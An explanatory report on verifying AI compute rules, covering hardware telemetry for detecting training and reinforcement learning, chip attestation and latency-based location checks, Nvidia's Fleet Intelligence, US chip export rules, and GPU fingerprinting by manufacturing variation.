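# Identifying AI Chips and Detecting Reinforcement Learning from Hardware Telemetry

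## What does a verifier want to know about a chip, and what can the chip report?

Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic that such models need. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). The most advanced models need thousands of these chips, which are expensive and come from very few manufacturers. Many proposals for regulating AI would therefore have a government or treaty body track the chips and check what their operators do with them. Part of that checking relies on telemetry, measurements of a chip's state or activity, such as its power draw or memory use. The chip may report these measurements itself, or an outside instrument may take them.

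Writers on the subject borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover operates the chips and must show that it is following a rule, and the verifier checks the prover's claim. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the prover can be a company or a state, and the verifier can be a government body or a third party.

### One rule, two questions

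A simple rule would allow registered chips to serve existing models to users but forbid anyone from training a model on them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty close to this. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller runs. For further training of existing models, the ceiling is lower, at 10^23 FLOP. Each state would also register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, listing its location, chip type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and would update the register at least every 90 days.

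The rule raises two questions about any given chip: which chip is this, and what is it doing?

A register identifies chips but doesn't show what they are being used for. An inspector could match ten thousand serial numbers against a list and still not know whether the chips were serving customers or training a new model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) raises this objection to schemes that only register and locate chips.

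Readings that show permitted work are also of little use if the verifier cannot tell which chip produced them, because the prover could send readings from a machine doing permitted work and train on another. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes a similar trick against location checks, in which the prover moves the real chip and leaves a decoy behind to respond.

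Unregistered chips pose the same problem on a larger scale. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At that rate, a thousand unregistered H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that inference takes relatively few chips, so a verifier who also wants to control inference would need to monitor nearly all the relevant clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats locating chips and checking their use as separate goals, with the second depending on the first.

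### What the chips compute

An accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on many numbers at once, other units specialised for multiplying matrices, and fast memory close to the processor. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which matrix multiplication makes up over 90 per cent of the floating-point operations in large language models. A server often holds eight accelerators, a rack holds several servers, and a cluster connects many racks through fast links so that thousands of chips can work on one job.

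Running a trained model is called inference. In a forward pass, the chip runs an input, such as a user's question, through the model's layers to produce an output. A language model first processes the whole prompt (prefill) and then generates its reply one token, or word fragment, at a time (decode). The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, don't change during inference.

Training changes the weights, and each step of it has three phases:

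1. In the forward pass, the model produces an output, and the training program computes an error from it.
2. In the backward pass, the chips work out the gradient, which states for every weight how the error would change if that weight changed slightly.
3. In the optimizer update, the program moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In the simplest version, new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient).

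A large training run repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a token takes roughly three times as much as running the model on it. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a prover can move this energy use around or train less, but cannot eliminate it. However, their argument concerns energy per token, and a verifier with a power meter does not know how many tokens the chip processed. Running the model on three times as many tokens would take about the same amount of arithmetic as training, so the pattern over time matters as well as the total. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the most recognisable part of training is the optimizer update, which inference lacks. They expect memory speed to limit the update more than arithmetic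 does, which would explain why the chip briefly goes quiet.

Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a model produces answers or sequences of actions, called rollouts, and a program or another model scores them. The training program then updates the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Generating rollouts is inference, and only the updating stage contains a backward pass and an optimizer update. A detector that works on ordinary training may therefore miss much of reinforcement learning. Gargiulo and Kulp, for instance, recorded three variants of fine-tuning an existing model, none of which was reinforcement learning.

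### From weight snapshots to layers of verification

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early and influential design for this kind of monitoring. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split its weights into shards and place one on each chip. During training, each chip therefore always holds an up-to-date shard of the weights. Shavit proposed that the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, should copy this shard at random moments and store a hash of it, a short code that practically no other data would produce. The prover would keep a transcript of every training run, with data, settings and intermediate weights. An inspector could then take a hash from a chip and demand the transcript of the training run that produced it. Supply-chain tracking would stop the prover from accumulating chips that the verifier does not know about.

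The inspector does not have to visit every chip, as one of Shavit's examples shows. Suppose a prover owns 1,000 H100s and spends a year on a forbidden training run the size of PaLM, a Google language model that took about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The run needs about 82 of the chips, or 8 per cent. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those 82 will hold at least one from the past month. Inspecting a randomly chosen chip thus has a 7.7 per cent chance of exposing the run, and 29 inspections spread over the year have a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.077)^29, or about 90 per cent. A smaller run, such as one the size of GPT-3 (about 3 × 10^23 FLOP), requires 243 inspections for the same chance of detection.

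Shavit also noted that accelerators do other work, such as climate modelling, and that in 2023 there was no straightforward way to tell a training job from an exempt one. Some chips would have to go without the logging firmware, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the prover let the verifier monitor. Much of the later work on telemetry aims to close this gap.

Baker and colleagues place such measurements in a wider scheme of six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

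1. security features inside the chips
2. network taps on the data that passes between chips
3. analogue sensors, such as power meters
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence work

Telemetry belongs to the first three layers. Baker and colleagues mainly want the sensors so that the verifier can estimate how much computing the chips did in total and check that the prover's declared jobs account for nearly all of it. The same sensors could also serve the separate purpose of recognising training by its pattern. They expect the three technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research has advanced substantially, whereas the personnel layers need comparatively little preparation. Their scheme covers only large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips over several months.

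### Five channels

A telemetry channel is a route for a measurement to reach the verifier. The easiest to set up uses counters that Nvidia chips already expose through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML). Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them: processor utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the host computer. For an identity record, the chip signs a statement about itself with a built-in key, a procedure called attestation. In a challenge, the verifier sends the chip a task and checks both the answer and the time it took.

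The other two channels don't rely on the chip's own reporting. To measure power, Kimpson (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026) and Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the cables that feed a single GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applies the idea to a whole building and models its power draw as a fixed overhead plus the draw of the AI work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures all network traffic entering or leaving a data centre.

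| Channel | What is measured | Who controls the instrument | Typical sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip counters | Power, temperature, clock speeds, memory, utilisation, host traffic | The chip measures; software on the host machine collects | Once a second (Rahman and Tajdari) |
| Signed identity records | Which device this is and what software it has loaded | The chip's maker supplies key and firmware; the prover holds the chip | On request |
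| Responses to challenges | Correctness and delay of an answer | The verifier sets and times the task; the prover's chip computes it | On request; about 2.9 seconds per run (Tee and Happel) |
| External power probes | Current in the supply cable | The verifier | 200,000 samples a second (Kimpson) to 10 million (Gargiulo and Kulp) |
| Network meters | Data entering, leaving or crossing a data centre | The verifier, or both parties through a device they have vetted together | Continuous; all traffic or a random sample |

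In five seconds, nine counters read once a second produce 45 numbers, while Gargiulo and Kulp's probe produces 50 million. An event that lasts a tenth of a second can fall between two counter readings, but the probe samples it a million times. The probe measures only one aspect of the chip's activity, though, while the counters cover several.

### Two kinds of prover

How much it matters who controls the instrument depends on who might cheat. In the first of two cases that Rahman and Tajdari distinguish, a cloud customer rents time on chips and controls only its own programs. The cloud provider controls the hardware, the operating system, and the software that divides the machine among customers, so it can read the counters directly. The customer can disguise training only by changing the work itself, for example by slowing it down or mixing it with inference. It can also split a run among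 several providers so that each sees only a part below the reporting threshold.

A hardware operator controls the whole machine, including the software that collects the readings, and could replace the readings with invented or old ones. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold for this prover only if protected hardware prevents such substitution. An external probe avoids the problem, but Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that the verifier then needs physical access to the chips and probably a continuous presence on site. A cloud provider can be both the verifier of its customers' work and the prover when a regulator inspects it.

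Shavit assumes that the prover will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. Refusing an inspection would then itself be a sign of guilt, so the verifier can concentrate on concealed violations.

### How to score a detector

A workload classifier is a program that assigns a stretch of telemetry, called a window, to a class such as training, inference or non-AI work. Suppose a verifier tests one on 100 windows that contain training and 900 that contain permitted work. The classifier flags 90 of the training windows and wrongly flags 27 of the permitted ones.

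- Recall is the share of training that it catches: 90 of 100, or 90 per cent.
- The false positive rate is the share of permitted work that it wrongly flags: 27 of 900, or 3 per cent.
- Accuracy is the share of all windows that it labels correctly: 90 + 873 out of 1,000, or 96.3 per cent.

Accuracy can mislead, because a program that never flags anything would score 90 per cent here and catch no training. A low false positive rate can also mislead when violations are rare. If 10 windows in 10,000 contained training, the classifier would raise about 9 correct alarms and 300 false ones. The verifier can move the alarm threshold to reduce one kind of error, but this increases the other. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud provider that does not want to accuse paying customers.

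The scores also depend on what counts as training. Kimpson labels a window as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer update, so a window that contains only rollout generation doesn't count, even when the chip is part of a reinforcement-learning run.

Finally, a classifier may do well only on cases that resemble the examples used to build it. Researchers check for this with a held-out test, in which they exclude a model, a type of chip or a behaviour from those examples and then measure performance on it. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate over their whole collection, but it detected only 43 to 87 per cent of the hardest disguised training when the examples had not included that form of disguise. The second result is a better guide to how the classifier would perform against a prover who intends to cheat, since such a prover will look for a method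 that the verifier has not seen.

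## How does a chip prove its identity with a built-in key?

A serial number is weak evidence of identity, because anyone who knows it can print it on another chip or program a computer to report it. Payment cards had the same weakness when thieves could copy the magnetic stripe, so banks put a small processor with a secret key into each card. The card signs the details of each purchase with this key, which proves that it holds the key without revealing it. Recent AI accelerators can prove their identity in much the same way.

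### Signatures, certificates and nonces

The chip holds a private key, which is a secret number it can use to compute a signature for any message. Anyone may know the matching public key and use it to check the signature, but the public key can't be used to produce one. The check fails if even one character of the message changes.

A verifier who receives a public key still needs to know whose it is, so the chip's maker signs a certificate, a short document stating that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Makers usually do this in a chain, where a closely guarded root key signs the certificates of a few intermediate keys, which then sign the certificates of individual chips. The verifier needs to know only the root's public key in advance.

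Attestation typically runs as follows:

1. During manufacture, the maker gives each chip its own private key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, a fresh random number.
3. The chip computes hashes of its firmware and security settings. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
4. The chip signs the nonce and the measurements together and returns them with its certificate.
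5. The verifier checks the signature with the chip's public key, follows the chain of certificates up to the root, and makes sure that the maker has not revoked any of them.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with the maker's values for approved firmware.

Without the nonce, a prover could record a valid reply, ship the chip abroad and replay the recording at the next check. A 256-bit nonce has about 10^77 possible values, so even a prover with a billion stored replies would have practically no chance of having the right one.

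*Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization* (Nvidia, 2026) describes a version of this procedure in Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data centres. A program on the host computer, called an agent, obtains the measurements from the chip, signed with a key whose certificate leads back to Nvidia's root. The agent sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates whenever it builds the chip's firmware. The service returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence repeats the check every day, or whenever the operator asks.

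An outside verifier that relies on that result has to trust Nvidia. The verifier could do the comparison itself, but it would still depend on Nvidia for the keys and the reference values. A US regulator may accept this more readily than a Chinese one.

The table shows which deceptions attestation can catch.

| What the prover does | Does attestation catch it? |
|---|---|
| Copies a registered serial number onto a fake chip | Yes: the fake has no certified key |
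| Replays an old reply | Yes: the reply contains the wrong nonce |
| Makes a new key and certifies it without the maker | Yes: the chain does not lead to the maker's root |
| Loads altered firmware onto a genuine chip | Yes, as long as the part of the chip that takes the measurements is intact |
| Moves a genuine chip to another country | No: the reply is equally valid anywhere |
| Rents a genuine chip to a forbidden customer | No: the reply does not mention customers |
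| Trains a forbidden model on a genuine chip | No: training runs on approved firmware |
| Extracts the key and puts it in another device | No: the signature is correct |

### What a valid reply leaves open

A valid reply shows that a device holding the registered chip's key has just answered and reported approved firmware. Firmware operates the chip, while the programs that train or run a model are ordinary software running on top of it. A chip could therefore pass its check every morning and run forbidden training for the rest of the day. For the check to cover the chip's workload, the chip would also have to sign readings of its activity, which raises other problems.

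A missing reply is harder to interpret. The chip may have failed, lost its network connection, gone into storage or been shipped abroad. Among thousands of chips a few are always offline, so the verifier needs a rule for how long a chip may go without answering before an inspector visits. With daily checks, an operator who disconnects a chip just after it passes also has nearly 24 hours before the next check.

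Even so, regular attestation would make some smuggling methods harder. US prosecutors have accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the alleged scheme involved falsifying paperwork, using dummy server shells and shipping the real hardware onward after inspections. The shells would fail attestation because they cannot sign a nonce, but the real servers could still sign one in China, so the verifier also needs some evidence of where the answer comes from.

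### Estimating location from response delay

The verifier can get such evidence by timing the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The nonce has to travel to the chip and the signed reply has to travel back, so if the whole exchange takes T milliseconds, then:

distance ≤ 200 km × T / 2

A round trip of 10 ms means the chip is within 1,000 km of the verifier's server, and 2 ms means it is within 200 km. The chip cannot begin its answer early because it does not yet have the nonce. The operator can place a relay close to the server, but the relay cannot sign, so it has to forward the nonce to the chip and wait for the signature.

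The result is an upper limit on the chip's distance, not an exact location. Cables take indirect routes, network equipment holds messages in queues, and the chip needs time to compute the signature. These delays make the chip seem farther away than it is. The operator cannot make a distant chip seem closer than the speed of the signal allows.

Suppose a register lists a chip in Singapore, and the verifier has a server there. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from Shenzhen over fibre would take at least 26 ms. If the chip's reply arrives in 4 ms, the chip is within 400 km. It might be in Singapore, in Kuala Lumpur or on the nearby Indonesian islands, but it is not in Shenzhen. A reply after 30 ms could come from Shenzhen or from a Singapore data centre with a slow connection. An honest operator therefore needs a good connection to a nearby server to show that a chip has stayed where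 it should be.

The method can fail near a border even when the connection is fast. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a 2 ms reply to a server in Hanoi does not show which side of the border the chip is on. With servers in several cities, the verifier can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap. This narrows the area but doesn't give an address.

The limit also depends on the signal speed that the verifier assumes. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier that suspects the prover has built a radio link should use that figure, which raises the limit for a 10 ms reply from 1,000 to 1,500 km. Over fibre, each millisecond that the chip spends signing adds 100 km to the limit. If the verifier knows that signing takes at least 4 ms, it can subtract that time, which lowers the limit for a 10 ms reply over fibre to 600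 km.

Nvidia has published little about how its software locates a chip. Its technical post explains the signature check step by step, but on location it mentions only "compute zones", groups of machines that the operator has enrolled at the same physical or cloud site. Tom's Hardware reports that the software estimates location from chip telemetry and network delay. Network delay alone cannot pinpoint a GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* calls the location approximate, although Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the service can pinpoint each GPU.

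### Fleet Intelligence in practice

Nvidia introduced the service in December 2025 to help operators keep large numbers of chips healthy and busy, and made it generally available on 11 May 2026. It is free for owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The operator installs the agent, whose source code is public. The agent only reads data and does not change the host's configuration. As Jacobs notes, Nvidia cannot use the service to switch a chip off.

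In the agent's code repository, Nvidia lists what it monitors:

- on the GPU: power, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation, memory and error reports
- on the host: processor, memory, disk and network use
- in the surrounding system: drivers, Nvidia's CUDA software, network links between servers, and containers (the packages in which operators run programs)

The GPU readings are largely the same counters that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses to detect training. Nvidia presents the readings as a way to spot faults and idle chips, and its description doesn't suggest that it tries to identify workloads. But operators who run the agent already send Nvidia much of the data such a classifier would need.

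These readings are less trustworthy than the attestation result. The signature covers only the measurements of the chip's integrity, so an operator could still falsify the power and utilisation figures, as Rahman and Tajdari warn. According to Nvidia's operator guide, *RPM Installation*, installing the agent requires full administrator rights on the machine, which would be enough to alter the agent.

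Fleet Intelligence monitors three generations of chips, from oldest to newest Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets its registration threshold in H100s, which are Hopper chips. A verifier could therefore use Fleet Intelligence to collect an H100's temperature but not to prove its identity. Older chips also matter for smuggling. Tom's Hardware cites an investigation by C4ADS, a non-profit research group, that traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia GPUs moving through Southeast Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025, including H100s and the even older A100s.

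Operators could decline to use the service at first, so Jacobs judged it unlikely to work as an anti-smuggling control. During 2026, Nvidia reportedly began to require it from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neocloud" providers, companies whose main business is renting out AI accelerators, outside the United States. Nvidia describes the service as a way for neoclouds to verify the identity and location of their chips during US Commerce Department audits.

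By then the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a large deployment for a tool of this kind, though Nvidia's own cloud alone runs hundreds of thousands. The announcement singles out neoclouds, so a foreign university or manufacturer buying chips for its own use seems to fall outside the requirement. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties would apply. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

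### US rules on where chips are and who uses them

In early December 2026, Nvidia's requirement was still a company policy, but Congress was close to passing a law on the same subject. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026 (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval the bill needed to go into the annual defence act. It went in with few changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The defence act still has to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

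The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, within a year of the bill becoming law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version, in which the mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would qualify. That version would also let the department accept companies' existing security practices and waive some requirements if they threatened US competitiveness. The department could therefore choose to require signed, timed replies from every exported chip, or little more than regular stocktaking.

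Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that an operator who knows when an audit is due can move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman prefers random or short-notice visits. In the Super Micro case, the real servers allegedly left after the inspections, which supports this objection.

The industry disputed whether timed signals would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Two weeks later, Nvidia promised customers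 a tool to verify location. The announcement makes Foster's account more plausible, but it doesn't show how accurate the tool is or how well it would resist an operator trying to falsify a chip's location.

A chip's location doesn't determine who uses it, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A data centre also needs a licence if it begins to serve such customers later.

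The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Chips in several data centres count together if the operator runs the sites as one system.

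The rule relies on paperwork to identify a data centre's customers. Exporters should keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers and their owners. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that if a data centre does not supply enough information, this counts as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve. Attestation cannot replace these records, because a chip's key identifies the chip and not the person renting it.

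One exemption from the licence requirement depends on the workload and covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. A Chinese retailer could rent a thousand H100s for recommendations and use them to train a language model instead. The customer records would still be correct and every chip would still pass attestation, so only evidence about what the chips were computing could reveal the switch.

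### When the key leaves the chip

Everything above assumes that the private key exists only inside the registered chip. But the operator has physical access to the chip and, with enough skill and the right equipment, may be able to extract the key. Any ordinary computer with the key could then produce the chip's signature.

Someone who extracts the key can defeat the identity, firmware and location checks. Suppose the operator in the Singapore example extracts the key, ships the accelerator to Shenzhen and leaves behind a small computer that holds the key. The computer receives each new nonce and signs it correctly. It can also sign false measurements that show approved firmware. Because it answers within a millisecond, the verifier concludes that the chip is less than 100 km away, when it is 2,600 km away. If the accelerator in Shenzhen never connects to the verifier, there will be no second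 reply with the same key to reveal the fraud. The maker can revoke the certificate, but only after someone discovers the theft.

The damage depends on which key the operator obtains. A single chip's key lets the operator hide one chip, so hiding a thousand would take a thousand extractions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of each extraction, the value of each chip, and how many chips the operator ruins in the attempt. A stolen intermediate or root key would be far worse, because the thief could certify any number of nonexistent chips.

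How reliable attestation is also depends on whether the chips' operator wants to cheat. Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence's attestation on its confidential computing technology, which protects a customer's programs and data from others with access to the same machine. An operator that uses Fleet Intelligence to check its own chips has no reason to attack them. But someone verifying compliance with AI rules may face an operator that owns the chips, can work on them undisturbed for years and has the help of a state's laboratories. Attestation's success with cooperative operators is weak evidence that it would withstand a hostile one.

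Physical inspections can limit the damage, and as in Shavit's example, a random sample is enough. Suppose an operator has replaced 50 of 1,000 registered chips with small computers that hold the extracted keys. An inspector who physically examines 60 chosen at random has a chance of about 1 − 0.95^60, or 95 per cent, of finding at least one replacement. Like the audits that Rehman criticises, these inspections work only if the operator has no warning.

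Between visits, the verifier needs a test that an operator cannot pass with a stolen key alone. A small computer with the key would fail a task that only an accelerator can finish in time, because it lacks an accelerator's thousands of arithmetic units. But an operator could still pass by putting the key into another accelerator of the same model. To detect this, Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by its hardware fingerprint, the small manufacturing differences between it and other chips.

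## Can a chip be recognised by its manufacturing differences?

No factory can make two chips exactly alike. The transistors on one chip switch a little faster, or leak a little more current, than those on the next. This changes the clock speed that each chip can reach, so chips of the same model perform differently (*ClusterBench*, 2026). In *PRISM* (2025), Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues timed identical matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs and found that speed varied between chips by 1.64 to 14.04 per cent, depending on the test. *GEM* (2026) reports measurements in which the same chips remained the fastest and the slowest when the load changed.

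Speed alone would still be a poor identifier, because a single chip's speed also varies from run to run. When Golden and colleagues repeated a multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU, the times varied by 0.98 to 6.46 per cent. *PACER* (2026) finds significant variation of this kind in language-model work, which consists of short bursts that change faster than the chip's power management can respond.

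A hardware fingerprint therefore records a pattern across many parts of the chip. A large GPU divides its arithmetic units among a hundred or more streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each of which runs its own share of a program. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) reports how long each SM took to read from the cache that all SMs share. On one L40, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, the delay ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles. A second L40 had almost the same average delay (277.8 cycles against 277.5), but the SM-by-SM delays on the two chips had a correlation of only 0.63, and a classifier told the chips apart every time. Besides manufacturing variation, a likely cause is that Nvidia enables only 142 of the 144 SMs in the L40's design, and not necessarily the same 142 on every chip.

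Monfared and colleagues describe tiny rounding differences in a GPU's arithmetic that reveal its model but can't identify the individual chip, because all chips of that model share them.

### From laser tokens to graphics cards

Engineers call an object identified in this way a physically unclonable function (PUF). The verifier sends it an input (the challenge), and its physical irregularities determine the output (the response). Nobody should be able to build a second object with the same irregularities. *Quantum Computer Fingerprinting using Error Syndromes* (2025) traces the idea to two works from 2002. Pappu and colleagues shone a laser through a token full of randomly placed particles and used the resulting speckle pattern to identify it. Gassend and colleagues used manufacturing differences in silicon circuits instead.

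Those circuits were built for identification, but Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022) showed in *DRAWNAPART* that ordinary GPUs can be identified too. To test whether a website could track visitors by their hardware, the researchers used only the graphics functions that a web browser offers. Their program had the GPU draw several points at once, with a slow calculation for one point and a trivial one for the rest. The total time then depended mainly on the part of the GPU that handled the slow point. They repeated this for different points and used the list of times as the fingerprint.

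Laor and colleagues tested 88 computers and phones in nine groups of similar devices. With the best settings, their classifier identified the right device in 95.8 per cent of trials among ten computers with Nvidia GTX 1650 cards, but in only 36.7 per cent among six Samsung phones. They also swapped the processors of two computers, including the graphics units. The classifier matched each processor to the computer it came from, which shows that it had not learned some other feature of each machine.

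Results were much weaker in a larger and less controlled group. Volunteers installed a browser extension that collected fingerprints from 2,550 devices over seven months. Using one earlier collection from each of about 2,000 of these devices, the researchers matched a fingerprint to the right device 5.4 per cent of the time. With ten earlier collections, they succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time. Guessing would have succeeded 0.05 per cent of the time, so the fingerprints helped to tell devices apart but were far from enough to identify one by themselves.

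The same researchers also recorded the order in which parts of the GPU obtained a lock, a permission that only one part can hold at a time. On ten identical computers, this method was 98 per cent accurate and took 150 milliseconds instead of about 8 seconds. *LockedApart* (Laor and Oren, 2025) developed the method further, making it 16 times as fast as DrawnApart on six identical GTX 1650 computers, and up to 1.5 times as accurate. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025) used a shared counter instead of the lock and identified the right device among 500 in 70 per cent of cases.

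### The counter race

Tee and Happel adapted the counter method to data-centre chips, for the case in which an operator has extracted a chip's key. They wanted a test that runs as ordinary software, with no change to how the factory makes the chips and no extra instruments. The test has four steps:

1. Before the sale, the verifier picks a set of random numbers, called seeds, runs the fingerprinting program on each chip with each seed, and stores the results.
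2. After the sale, the verifier's server sends the chip one of these seeds, which it has not used before.
3. The chip runs the program with that seed and returns the result.
4. The server compares the result with the stored ones and checks how long the reply took.

The program runs in many rounds on all SMs in parallel. In each round it selects one thread (a single strand of the program's work) on each SM, makes it wait briefly, and then has it read a shared counter and add one. A thread that reads 0 arrived first, one that reads 1 arrived second, and so on. The numbers from all SMs and rounds form the fingerprint. The SMs' different distances from the shared cache, as in Alpay and Başaran's map, may partly explain why the order differs between chips. But Tee and Happel improved the program by trial and error, because Nvidia doesn't publish enough about the chip's interior to predict the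 effect.

The seed determines which threads take part and how long each one waits. A different seed produces a different race, so an operator cannot reuse an earlier result to answer a new challenge. Tee and Happel tested this with 16 seeds on eight GPUs and found that different seeds produced clearly distinct fingerprints.

Two runs on the same chip rarely agree exactly, so the verifier needs a measure of similarity. Tee and Happel use the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between corresponding numbers:

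distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

Suppose a chip with four SMs has the registered fingerprint (0, 1, 2, 3). A reply of (0, 2, 1, 3) has a distance of 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 from it. A reply of (3, 1, 0, 2) has a distance of 3 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 6. The first reply is more likely to come from the registered chip.

For the main test, they rented 24 Nvidia H200 accelerators from a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They treated eight of every ten runs as the registered set and the other two as later checks, and combined the results over the possible splits. For each check, they found the closest registered fingerprint with the same seed and noted whether it came from the same chip.

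| Check | Correct chip found | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

A second run helps because a chip occasionally produces an unusual fingerprint but seldom does so twice. The intervals are about what 480 independent runs and 240 independent pairs would give. But all the runs came from the same 24 chips, so the intervals indicate how reliably the method would recognise those chips again, not how it would perform on a much larger number of chips.

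### Checking a claim and searching a register

A location check normally starts with a claim that the reply comes from a particular chip, such as chip 4,711. The verifier only has to compare the reply with that chip's stored fingerprints and decide whether they are close enough. If an inspector finds a chip with no label, the verifier has to search the whole register for the closest match. Searching is harder because every additional chip in the register adds another chance of a mistake.

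| Study | Devices to choose from | Correct device found |
|---|---|---|
| Alpay and Başaran | 2 L40s | 100% |
| Laor and colleagues, laboratory | 10 GTX 1650 computers | 95.8% |
| Tee and Happel | 24 H200s | 98.8%, or 100% with two runs |
| Hohentanner and colleagues | 500 devices | 70% |
| Laor and colleagues, volunteers | About 2,000 devices | 5.4–9.2% |

The studies used different hardware and methods, so group size is not the only reason for the decline. Even so, the table gives reason to doubt that a result from 24 chips would hold for a national register.

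Tee and Happel's 24 chips form 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs, and the program confused none of them when it used two runs per check. By a common rule of thumb, an event that doesn't occur in n independent trials probably has a true rate below 3/n, which here is 3/276, or about 1.1 per cent. The real rate could be far lower, but 276 pairs are too few to show it. In a register of 100,000 chips, a rate of 1 per cent would mean that each chip could be confused with about 1,000 others. The register would contain about 5 billion pairs, so the rate would have to be below 1 in 5 billion for the verifier to expect fewer than one confused pair.

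Even the 1 per cent bound is too low, because the pairs are not independent. Each chip belongs to 23 pairs, so a chip unusually close to the average could be confused with many others. If the verifier counts only pairs that share no chip, 24 chips give 12 pairs, and the upper bound rises to about 22 per cent.

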